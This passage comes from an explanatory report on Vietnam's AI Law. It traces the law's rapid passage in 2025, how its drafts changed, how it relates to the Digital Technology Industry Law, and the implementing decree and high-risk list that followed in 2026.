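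2. set up risk management, control its training data and keep technical records;
3. make sure that recruiters can oversee the tool and override it;
4. assess the tool against these requirements, or hire an outside body if the tool is on the certification list.

The retailer may put the tool into service only after that. It must use the tool for its stated purpose, keep a person able to intervene, and report serious incidents. If the tool causes damage even though the retailer has met these duties, the retailer pays compensation and must rely on its contract with the software company to recover the money. A rejected applicant can get a general description of how the tool works, but the AI Law gives them no right to learn why the tool ranked them low.

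The compliance deadline depends on when the tool launched. If it was already operating in January, both firms have until 1 March 2027, because recruitment is not among the sectors given 18 months. If the company launched it on 2 March 2026, all these duties applied immediately, so a company with a nearly finished product had a good reason to release it in February.

### Did the additions need a separate law?

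The Assembly could have put almost all of these additions into the Digital Technology Industry Law with the same legal force. That law already covered a mix of subjects, with its own prohibitions, database, infrastructure and funding, and it also amended the Labour Code. An amended AI chapter would have been long, perhaps thirty articles in a law that originally had 51, but its length would have been a drafting problem rather than a legal one.

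The strongest reason for a separate statute is that the new rules apply well beyond the technology industry. Public agencies that use high-risk AI must write impact assessments under Article 27. Schools must include basic AI in the compulsory curriculum under Article 23, and Article 6 calls for stricter risk management in healthcare and education. The industry law applies to those "engaged or involved in the digital technology industry", a description that fits schools poorly. The Assembly could have widened that wording, but doing so would have made the law's title misleading.

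However, the two laws are not fully separate. A hospital can now find its main duties in the AI Law, but an AI developer still has to read the industry law for its incentives. The October draft had a clause on which law would prevail if the AI Law conflicted with another law, but the enacted version does not. The industry law allows a company to use whichever incentive is most favourable, which should prevent most disputes about money.

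A separate law was therefore a reasonable choice, mainly for the sake of organisations outside the technology industry. The additions did not require a separate law, but they did require legislation, because a decree would have been a weak basis for the new bans and for making deployers pay for damage even when they had followed the rules.

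## How the law was passed within four months

Minister Nguyen Manh Hung announced on 29 August 2025 that Vietnam would have an AI law by the end of the year, and the National Assembly passed the law 103 days later. The Assembly had the bill for 33 of those days, compared with almost nine months for the Digital Technology Industry Law.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The Standing Committee adjusts the legislative programme without adding an AI bill |
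| 29 August | Hung announces an AI law by the end of the year |
| 29 September | The ministry publishes its first draft |
| 6 and 10 October | Drafts 2.0 and 5.0 |
| 15 October | Companies and lawyers comment at a workshop |
| 18 October | The Justice Ministry appraises the bill |
| 20 October | Public consultation ends and the Assembly's tenth session opens |
| 7 November | The government submits the bill to the Assembly |
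| 17 November | The Standing Committee reviews it |
| 21 November | The science committee presents its review to the full Assembly |
| 10 December | The Assembly passes the law |

### Drafting and consultation

The ministry took a month to produce its first public draft. It could build on the AI chapter, the EU's act and its own June 2024 guidelines on responsible AI research, issued with Australian help, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam moves towards comprehensive legal framework for AI* (2025). Deputy Minister Bui Hoang Phuong said in September that the ministry was also trying out AI to save time drafting legal documents. VietnamPlus does not report whether the ministry used AI to draft this bill.

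The public had three weeks to comment, until 20 October (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The text kept changing during that time, and its version number went from 2.0 to 5.0 in four days. Lexcomm Vietnam, in comments dated 13 October, treated the 10 October text as only the second draft. Anyone who had prepared comments on the September text had ten days to check them against the 10 October version.

The national chamber of commerce held its workshop with the ministry and the Assembly's science committee on 15 October. VCCI (2025) reports that Tran Van Khai, the committee's vice-chairman, said it was urgent to pass the law at the next session. The government had not yet submitted the bill, nor had his committee reviewed it. Dau Anh Tuan of the chamber said the ministry had drafted the bill "in a short time" but that it was still close to many international standards.

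The Justice Ministry checks whether a bill is consistent with the constitution and other laws. Its appraisal, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Bộ Tư pháp, 2025), is dated 18 October, two days before the consultation ended, so it cannot have taken account of the last comments. The Assembly's library keeps the document in a restricted collection, so outsiders cannot easily find out what the ministry criticised.

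### A crowded session

The government submitted the bill almost three weeks into the Assembly's session. Deputies heard the science committee's review on 21 November and voted 19 days later. According to VOV's *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 429 of the 434 deputies who took part voted in favour. They made up about 91% of the Assembly's full membership.

The deputies had many other bills to study. On the same day, they passed amendments to the intellectual property law and a revised law on high technology, with similar majorities. The government's steering committee on science and technology had planned to send eight bills in its field to this session, according to the State Bank of Vietnam. The session produced nearly 30% of the laws and law-making resolutions that the Assembly adopted in its five-year term, VietnamPlus reports. Lopsided votes are also normal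 in Vietnam's one-party system, so the vote on the AI bill is weak evidence that deputies had examined it closely.

### Who set the deadline?

The public record does not clearly show who decided that the law had to pass in 2025. The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam to pass first artificial intelligence law and unveil national strategy* covers Hung's announcement of 29 August but does not mention any Party instruction or government order setting the date. *AI law to be enacted in 2025* (Khanh Chi, 2025) reports that Hung repeated the target on 15 September. Phuong was slightly more cautious on 26 September and spoke only of submitting the bill by the end of the year.

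Resolution 57 had made technology law a priority but had not listed an AI law. The Politburo's later Resolution 66 of 30 April 2025, *Về đổi mới công tác xây dựng và thi hành pháp luật* (Bộ Chính trị, 2025), concerns law-making itself. In it, the Party leaders called for laws that mostly set out a framework and principles and leave the government to settle details that may change. They also wanted officials to stop banning whatever they could not manage, and to create a legal basis for new subjects such as AI.

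The AI Law fits that description well, since about half of its articles leave details to the government. This framework approach helps explain how the Assembly could finish so quickly. However, Resolution 66 covers legislation in general and does not set a date for an AI law.

The political calendar may be a better explanation. This was the last regular session before voters elected a new Assembly in March 2026, so a bill that missed it would have gone to new deputies. This is an inference, since officials do not seem to have given this reason. The other natural deadline was 1 January 2026, when the old AI chapter took effect, but the final law took effect two months too late to prevent the chapter from applying to companies.

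#### The legislative programme and the shortened procedure

The National Assembly Standing Committee's *Resolution 97/2025/UBTVQH15 adjustments to the 2025 Legislative Program* (2025) changed the programme on 28 August but did not add the AI bill. The bill was therefore not on the programme when Hung promised the law a day later. The Standing Committee must have added it afterwards, but it is unclear when or by which resolution.

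The missing resolution would probably also show whether the bill used the shortened procedure. Ordinarily, a ministry first works out and justifies its policy, then drafts the bill, publishes it for comment and sends it for appraisal. The shortened procedure, meant for urgent cases, lets drafters skip the separate policy stage and shorten the later ones. VietnamPlus' *Legislative programme for 2025 adjusted* (2025) reports that the Standing Committee allowed it for two other bills at the same session.

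Whether it did the same for the AI bill remains uncertain. The bill went through public consultation, appraisal and committee review. But the ministry received its task in late August and published a full draft on 29 September, which left almost no time for a separate policy study. The bill's passage in a single session does not settle the question, because the Assembly can also do that under the ordinary procedure.

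### What changed between the drafts

The bill became much shorter. The 10 October draft had at least 56 articles, compared with 35 in the law.

The law's scope also widened and then narrowed before it passed. In the National Assembly's draft of 6 October, the provision on state management covered AI "in Vietnam". A new draft four days later extended it to activities abroad that affect users or organisations in Vietnam, which could have covered many foreign services. The enacted text returns to AI activities in Vietnam.

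Both October drafts exempted research and testing that stayed inside an organisation. The enacted scope article exempts only defence, security and cryptography.

The drafters do not appear to have published a reply to each comment, so their responses have to be inferred from the text of the law. They seem to have agreed with Lexcomm Vietnam on some points. The firm wanted the ban on dangerous fake content to target the people who make or spread it, and the final law prohibits acts, whereas the draft prohibited types of system. Lexcomm had also pointed out that the draft used the term "importer" twice without defining it, an error that a slower process would probably have caught before publication.

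Other answers are less satisfying. The draft gave people a right to an explanation of high-risk decisions, and Lexcomm Vietnam asked whom they should write to and how soon the company had to reply. The drafters removed the right instead of adding a procedure. Tuan supported strict liability (liability without fault) for high-risk systems, but wanted rules on insurance, limits on the amounts and criteria for dividing the risk. The final law makes insurance voluntary and leaves deployers to recover their money through contracts.

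FPT (2025) proposed that the state send AI governance experts to help start-ups and small firms, and that it run trials for specific projects. The law partly meets this proposal by offering small firms free templates and self-assessment tools.

The science committee reviewed the bill late and criticized one of its central features, the requirement for technical files and activity logs before launch. Its chairman, Nguyen Thanh Hai, told the Assembly that this would raise costs and slow innovation, according to Anh Huy in *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections*. The committee wanted to move towards inspection after launch. It also asked for a clearer division of liability that would cover foreign suppliers and separate deliberate misuse from unforeseeable technical faults.

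The Assembly kept the requirements for files, logs and an assessment before use for high-risk systems, although most providers can do the assessment themselves. With 19 days left, the drafters had time to adjust these duties but hardly enough to replace them with a different system of supervision. The short timetable probably affected the Assembly's work most on this point.

### The missing rules in 2026

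The science committee had also urged the ministry to finish the implementing decree promptly, to avoid legal gaps. The ministry opened consultation on the draft decree on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) wrote the same month that the government still had to clarify many vague points in the law.

On 1 March, companies therefore had duties that depended on rules the government had not yet issued. Công an Nhân dân's *AI Law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* reported that the ministry was still preparing the list of high-risk systems. The main rules arrived over the next five and a half months:

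| Rule or system | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decree 142, the main implementing decree | Signed 30 April, in force 1 May |
| Decision 33, the list of high-risk systems | Signed 30 June, in force 15 August |
| Online portal for notifying the ministry | Not open on 5 June; later status unclear |
| Further guidance on conformity assessment | Pending on 5 June; later status unclear |
| Decree on the National AI Development Fund | Planned for 2026; unclear whether issued |
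| List of datasets and ethics framework | Planned; unclear whether issued |
| Decree on penalties | Needed for fines; unclear whether issued |

#### Decree 142

Decree 142 settled many practical questions. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that the decree gives companies 72 hours to report an urgent incident and five working days to report other serious ones, with a follow-up report due within 15 days. Providers generally do not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. Lexcomm had asked for similar protection of trade secrets during inspections.

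The government also used the decree to restore some of the old chapter's exemptions, which the Assembly had removed from the law. Systems for internal use and office-support tools may fall outside the high-risk and medium-risk categories. This makes the rules lighter for ordinary businesses, but in March companies could not have learned of these exemptions from the statute alone.

The decree took effect the day after the government signed it, before one of its central procedures was working. As of 5 June, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, the national portal for notifying the ministry had not opened, and the ministry had not announced a formal alternative. A company launching a medium-risk chatbot that month was legally required to notify the ministry but had no official way to do so. The decree also did not specify which cross-border services would require a foreign provider to set up a presence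 in Vietnam.

#### Decision 33

The prime minister signed the list of high-risk systems on 30 June, after a consultation that had also begun on 9 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The process from consultation to signing took 141 days, longer than the AI Law had taken from announcement to vote. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gave 15 August as the list's starting date.

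Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 systems on the list, 31 of them in transport and the rest in education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking and the courts. Many entries depend on how much a person is involved. Credit-scoring software, for example, is listed if it grants loans without a credit officer's independent approval.

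Recruitment is not one of the six sectors, so the hiring tool described earlier appears to be outside the list. Its maker could not have known this in March and might have spent months preparing for an assessment. The law's general criteria might still make such a tool high-risk.

Decision 33 also gave companies more time to comply. Under the AI Law, only systems already operating on 1 March 2026 had a transition period. The decision extends this to listed systems that were operating before 15 August, with the same final dates in 2027. Systems launched in the six months after that have until 1 March 2027. The extra time was sensible because companies could hardly comply with a list before it existed, but it is unclear whether a prime minister's decision can change dates set by a law.

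#### Was the speed to blame?

The government was also still working out the boundary between the AI Law and the Digital Technology Industry Law. In Decision 367, the AI Law's implementation plan, it told ministries and local authorities to check existing legislation for overlaps, "particularly provisions of the Law on Digital Technology Industry", according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*. Ideally, the drafters would have finished that work before the vote.

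Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because detailed rules for several sectors take time to write and companies often need further explanation after the rules appear. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) describes a press conference reported on 2 October, five months after Decree 142 took effect, at which ministry official Trần Anh Tú explained how Vietnamese firms could apply to test generative AI under relaxed rules. The official had to clarify that permission to test a system did not include permission to launch it.

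The early start date probably did more harm than the early vote. The Assembly could have passed the same law on 10 December and applied its main duties from September 2026, by which time companies would have had both the decree and the list. The Assembly removed the October draft's 18-month delay for high-risk duties, so its short timetable became a problem for companies and for the officials who had to write the remaining rules.
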